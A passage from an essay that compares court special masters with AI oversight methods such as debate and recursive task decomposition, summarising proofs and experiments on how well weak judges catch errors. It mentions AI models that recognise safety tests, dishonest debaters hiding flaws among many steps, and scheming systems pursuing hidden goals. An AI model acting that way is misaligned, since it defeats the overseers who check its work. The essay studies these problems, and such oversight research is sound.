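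Alice's guarantee therefore requires a stable argument, in which small doubts about the parts cannot create a large doubt about the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this stability with a number called ρ (rho). If each subanswer has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion may have at most a ρ% chance of being wrong, and the same ratio must hold for larger and smaller chances of error. If an argument has ten steps and all of them must be right, ρ is 10. If it takes a majority vote among many studies and two thirds of them support the conclusion, ρ is about 4, however many studies there are.

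They prove two main results:

- **An honest prover can win.** If Alice can answer every subquestion and her argument is stable enough, she can expect at least a certain positive reward whatever Bob does.
- **A dishonest prover cannot win on average.** For any strategy Alice uses, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her reward according to how often her answers are right. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but not vastly more if each claim has only a few subclaims.

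The second result holds even if Alice's argument is unstable, so the method errs on the side of safety. It may reject a true answer that Alice can defend only with an unstable argument.

These guarantees apply to averages over many questions, so the judge can still get an individual question wrong. The computation Bob needs grows at least eightfold with each extra subclaim in a split. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but its method for constructing that strategy requires the correct answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds the strategy. The paper contains no experiments.

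The main theorem also had an error when the paper first appeared in 2025, because of how it defined stability. Three people who co-wrote the July 2026 version found and corrected the error. It shows that people can overlook a flaw in a long argument even when the whole argument is written out.

### The October 2026 protocol

Li and colleagues found a simpler method for the same kind of stable argument. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. A rule agreed in advance, such as a majority vote, combines them. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with odds calculated from the rule, and they repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one a person can check.

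Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a topic support a certain method, counting 66 that do. If her conclusion is false, no more than 49 papers support it, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least about a 26% chance of finding an error. But if Alice counts only 50 supporting papers, a single error would overturn her conclusion, and a random pick might have only a 2% chance of finding it, so Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive to individual errors.

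If the debate has several levels, the chances multiply. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer. Repeating the debate 300 times would raise that chance to about 99%. If every claim had 99 subclaims, checking the whole tree would mean judging 970,299 small claims.

| | Prover-estimator debate | October 2026 protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What Bob does | Estimates the probability of each subclaim | Checks how sensitive the argument is, then picks a subclaim at random |
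| Who chooses where the debate continues | Alice | Bob |
| Does Bob's best strategy depend on Alice's? | Yes | No |
| What the guarantee covers | The average over many questions | Every individual question |

The new protocol should be easier to use in training, because honesty is the best strategy for each model whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob has to keep adapting to Alice, so developers would need to update him several times for each update to her.

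Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgment only by asking for verdicts. With three levels and a ρ of 4 at every split, any such protocol needs at least 52 verdicts to be right at least 90% of the time. They call their protocol "instance-optimal" because it comes close to the minimum for each argument, not only for the hardest ones.

The proof also means that this approach needs many verdicts to check a fragile argument. If every claim depends on ten necessary subclaims, ρ is 10, and three levels require on the order of 1,000 verdicts, as many as there are small claims in the tree. Long mathematical proofs are fragile in this way because one bad step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that models could write the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and save debate for claims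 that rest on many pieces of imprecise evidence.

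## Where does the comparison with AI oversight hold, and where does it fail?

A judge who refers accounts to a master and a person who splits a question among AI models both rely on work they could not fully redo. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, approaches this problem through US administrative law, under which courts review decisions by expert agencies. Judges may be unable to tell whether a decision is correct, but they can check that the agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey other legal models, including the rules on when an agent may pass duties to a sub-agent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) compares AI debate with litigation between opposing parties.

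Nobody appears to have compared special masters directly with recursive task decomposition. The comparison below is therefore an inference from how the two practices work, and no experiment has tested it.

| Step | Reference to a special master | Recursive task decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the subquestions? | The judge, after hearing the parties | A person or a model; in debate, usually the model whose answer is in dispute |
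| Who answers them? | Usually one master, whom the parties can investigate | Often copies of one model |
| What record remains? | The evidence and a written report | A transcript in debate; no tree of subquestions in a model that has finished training by amplification |
| Which answers does someone check? | Mainly those a party objects to | In debate, those on a branch that a debater or a random draw picks |
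| Who recombines the answers? | The master in the report, then the judge | A person, a model or a rule agreed in advance |

### Who divides the question?

The person who divides a question in court should have no stake in the answer, but in AI debate the model defending an answer often splits it into subclaims, and it can choose a split that hides any flaw. This is like letting a defendant draft the special master's instructions. Amplification is closer to a court in this respect, because a person asks the subquestions, at least until a second model learns to ask them.

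A neutral judge can also divide a question badly. In *Enforma*, Judge Letts never properly told his expert what to decide. Judge Pointer gave his experts on breast implants much clearer instructions, but newspaper readers could still mistake an answer about certain diseases for an answer about all diseases. Checking each answer would not have revealed either problem.

The legal limits on delegation are a poor guide to dividing a question for AI oversight. Under *La Buy* and *Stauble*, the judge must decide liability, however difficult the case, because of the parties' rights and the judge's constitutional role. Someone designing an oversight method would instead ask which parts a person can check. By that standard, a simple engineering test might be safe to delegate even if it decided who was liable, while an obscure damages calculation might not be.

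### Who answers?

Courts look for a neutral person to serve as master. A master has to disclose conflicts of interest, the parties can object, and a master who wants more work has a reputation to protect. Wanting more work can also lead a master to please the judge, as the repeat appointments in Waco suggest, but the parties at least know who the master is.

Developers cannot solve the oversight problem by appointing a neutral model. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* makes this point about inquisitorial legal systems, where a neutral magistrate runs the investigation. An AI magistrate would need a reliable incentive to seek the truth, and oversight is meant to supply that incentive. Courts can choose people with a history of honest work, while developers have to train a model to be honest and then find out whether the training succeeded.

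A developer has an advantage over a court because it can test a model on thousands of questions with known answers before relying on it, which no judge could do with a master. But the results help only if the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested, and Kolt and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can recognize safety tests.

### Objections and branches

The two practices are most alike in how they choose what to check. The judge reviews the findings that the parties object to, much as a person judging a debate reviews one branch of the argument that the debaters dispute. In the example of the failed joint venture, the judge removed almost three quarters of the errors by reviewing 20 of 200 findings.

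Some recent evidence suggests that narrowing a dispute helps a weak judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method that reduces a complex disagreement between AI consultants to a simpler point that the judge can verify. The method improved judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average. The masters in the AT&T case did something similar when they made both sides write down exactly what they disputed.

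Litigants and debating models have different incentives to object, though. A litigant may accept an error that helps both sides, or keep quiet for tactical reasons, as USG did about Judge Wolin's advisers. In a debate where one model's gain is the other's loss, each model benefits from exposing the other's errors. That should make debate better than litigation at catching errors that would suit both parties. Litigation is better at catching errors that come from ignorance, because opposing parties hire different experts and hold different documents, while two copies of one model may miss the same things.

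Silence also means something different in court than in debate. The rule in *Thomas v. Arn* is about fairness and finality, so a party that doesn't object to a finding can lose its right to appeal even if the finding is wrong. In debate, an opponent's failure to refute a claim is supposed to be evidence that the claim is true, though the strength of that evidence depends on how good the opponent is.

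Courts also have a version of the obfuscated arguments problem. A party may be sure that a report is wrong without being able to say where, but courts expect objections to be specific. That rule is sensible for an ordinary report by a neutral master, but it would protect a master who was trying to hide one false step among thousands.

### One level or many?

Referring a matter to a master is roughly one level of decomposition. Masters seldom delegate further, although the master in the Actos litigation had a deputy and Microsoft's technical committee hired engineers. An appeal adds another reviewer but does not split the question into smaller ones.

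AI oversight can divide a task much further than courts divide a dispute. If every question splits into ten, six levels produce a million small questions. A judge can, at least in principle, read a master's whole report, but nobody could read a million questions and their answers. Courts therefore have little experience of how errors build up over many levels.

The Marcos case is a partial exception, because the answers for 137 people determined the awards to more than 9,000 others. When the jury corrected some of the sample awards, nobody applied the corrections to the other awards. Software could do that automatically, but it could spread a mistaken correction just as easily.

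With so many questions, developers are also likely to reuse the same few models. *SLMJury* (2026) tested whether small language models could judge if answers were correct. The best panel of three reached 89.61% accuracy, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single model, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. Copies of one model would probably share even more mistakes than these different models did.

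### The adviser nobody answers

A technical adviser's role is closer to what AI researchers call "consultancy" than to decomposition, because no opponent disputes the advice. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and a judge can question that model. Researchers use consultancy as a baseline for testing debate.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports experiments in which people who could see a science fiction story answered a question about it before judges who could see only the passages quoted to them. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time when two people argued opposite sides, and 74% of the time when they heard from a single consultant. Consultants had to defend a wrong answer about half the time, and they convinced the judge in 40% of those cases. In just over half of the mistakes judges made with consultants, the judge failed to get the key evidence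 out of a dishonest consultant. When AI models replaced the human experts, debate did no better than a single consultant, partly because the models of the time were poor at arguing.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had a much stronger model argue about ten scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. 507 people acted as judges across the experiments, and about half of them started with a mistaken belief about the general subject. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Questioning a single consultant made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

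A typical technical adviser would probably do better than the lone assistant in these experiments, which had to defend a wrong answer half the time, because a court tries to appoint someone neutral. The experiments are more relevant to cases where the court has chosen a biased or dishonest adviser. They suggest that a judge's own questions are a weak protection against such an adviser, which supports the complaint about private advice in the California teachers' case.

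Having an opponent may also stop helping if an AI model does the judging, as it would have to for most of a million small questions. In one setting, Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could have been chance.

The gap in ability between the judge and the helper matters too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but all four did worse as the supervised system became stronger. A court's economist knows more economics than the judge but may be no better at law or at persuading people, while a future AI system could be better than its overseer at all three.

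### When the parts are still matters of judgment

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, question whether decomposition would work for research on making later AI systems safe, one of the tasks AI developers most want help with. Some developers hope to use AI agents for this research. Someone would then have to combine the results into an estimate of how likely the next system is to be "scheming", or secretly pursuing goals of its own.

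Splitting up that task can leave parts on which experts still disagree. For example, they may disagree about how much an experiment on a model deliberately trained to misbehave shows about a different system. Bowkis and colleagues think decomposition is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how far that is true of alignment research.

A judge reading a report can have the same difficulty. In *Hall*, two epidemiologists disagreed about the same studies, and the court's adviser thought both had reasoned properly. Judge Jones could not have learned from a separate finding on each study how much weight that study deserved. He could still decide the case, because the plaintiffs had the burden of proof. A developer could adopt a similar rule by refusing to use a system until the evidence for its safety was strong enough, but someone would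 still have to judge when the evidence met that standard.

The other problem that Bowkis and colleagues describe is correlated evidence. As an invented example, suppose ten studies test an unsafe system, and each has a 50% chance of wrongly clearing it. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten clear it is about 0.1%. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that all ten rely on a false assumption that would make every study clear the system. The chance that all ten clear it rises to about 5%, roughly fifty times as high. Each study may report its own results accurately, so checking the studies one at a time would not reveal the problem.

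Judge Pointer's panel had this problem on a small scale, because two of its four experts had used similar methods. Readers of the report could see that overlap, but models that share training data may have overlaps that nobody knows about.

Bowkis and colleagues add that training an AI on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Special masters also want the judge's approval, and may learn what a particular judge finds convincing. But they write few reports and get little feedback on each, so seeking approval should shape their work much less.

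### Weak checks and mistaken checkers

When a judge approves a wrong finding, the check may have been too weak to reveal the error, or the judge may have carried it out badly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) treats these as separate risks for a person who checks an AI model's claim. In its main example, a conference organizer checks a model's claim that a schedule has no conflicts by testing one requirement chosen at random. The organizer may pick a requirement that the schedule meets, or pick one that it violates but misread the times.

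They combine the two risks in a formula:

highest chance that a false claim passes = 1 − c × (1 − q)

Here q is the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the person does it correctly, and c is the lowest chance that the person does it correctly. The formula assumes the worst case, in which a false claim always passes a check done incorrectly.

Suppose a judge checks a master's figure for lost profits against the company's sales records. The numbers are again invented:

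| Situation | q | c | Highest chance that a wrong figure passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge uses the sales records | 20% | 90% | 28% |
| The judge makes no mistakes with them | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| The judge also compares the records with bank statements | 5% | 90% | 14.5% |
| The extra comparison makes the judge less reliable | 5% | 75% | 29% |

The last row shows that a stronger check can be useless if it is too hard for the person doing it. An adviser could make the judge more reliable by explaining the accounts, while an opposing party makes the check itself stronger by producing the bank statements.

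A judge who reads a transcript carefully, as in *Raddatz*, may still miss a lie that was obvious in the courtroom, so reading the transcript is a weak check. In *Stauble*, the trial judge seems to have hardly checked at all. Clear-error review is weak by design. The 2003 change to Rule 53 made the check stronger but did not help judges understand the subject.

More checks reduce the risk of accepting a false claim only if each has a known chance of catching an error that the earlier ones missed. Reading the same transcript twice may add very little. Each extra check can also reject a true claim by mistake. For a schedule with 100 requirements, Zhang and colleagues calculate that if the organizer does each check correctly 90% of the time, the schedule must pass more than 300 random checks to keep the risk of accepting a false claim to 5%, which is more work than going through the entire list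 three times.

We cannot apply the formula to a real judge because nobody has measured q or c. Zhang and colleagues have not tested their method on people either. They also exclude contested judgments, so the formula would not help with the epidemiologists' disagreement in *Hall*.

### Reaching an end and finding the truth

A court has to end a dispute in a way the parties have reason to accept. Florida lost its water case because it had not proved its claims, although the Supreme Court did not decide what had killed the oysters. The method Zhang and colleagues propose similarly rejects a claim if the checks run out, without showing that the claim is false. But the two states needed a ruling on the water, whereas researchers who get no reliable answer can keep working on the question.

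Courts also care about legitimacy for its own sake. The Third Circuit removed Judge Wolin without finding that he was biased, and the Seventh Circuit stripped a panel of its official status without deciding whether the panel was right about the Illinois hospitals. A researcher interested only in accuracy would want to know whether it was right. The contrast is weaker when AI systems help make public decisions. Caputo argues that public participation would make such decisions more legitimate as well as better informed.

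Courts rarely learn whether a delegated finding was true, though the judge who ordered tests for a seismic fault under a planned school was an exception. AI researchers can choose questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that only experts can check, and research problems that scientists solved after the model's training cutoff. Researchers could use these to measure how often an oversight method is wrong, which the surveys of masters and court-appointed experts could not do.

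Success on questions that experts can check may not carry over to questions that no expert can check. Researchers also cannot safely test an answer by trusting it and waiting to see what happens, because a dangerous system could do serious harm before anyone discovered the mistake. A court's mistake can be very serious too, as it would be for the C8 class members with prostate cancer if the panel was wrong about their disease, but the harm is usually limited to the people and claims the ruling covers.
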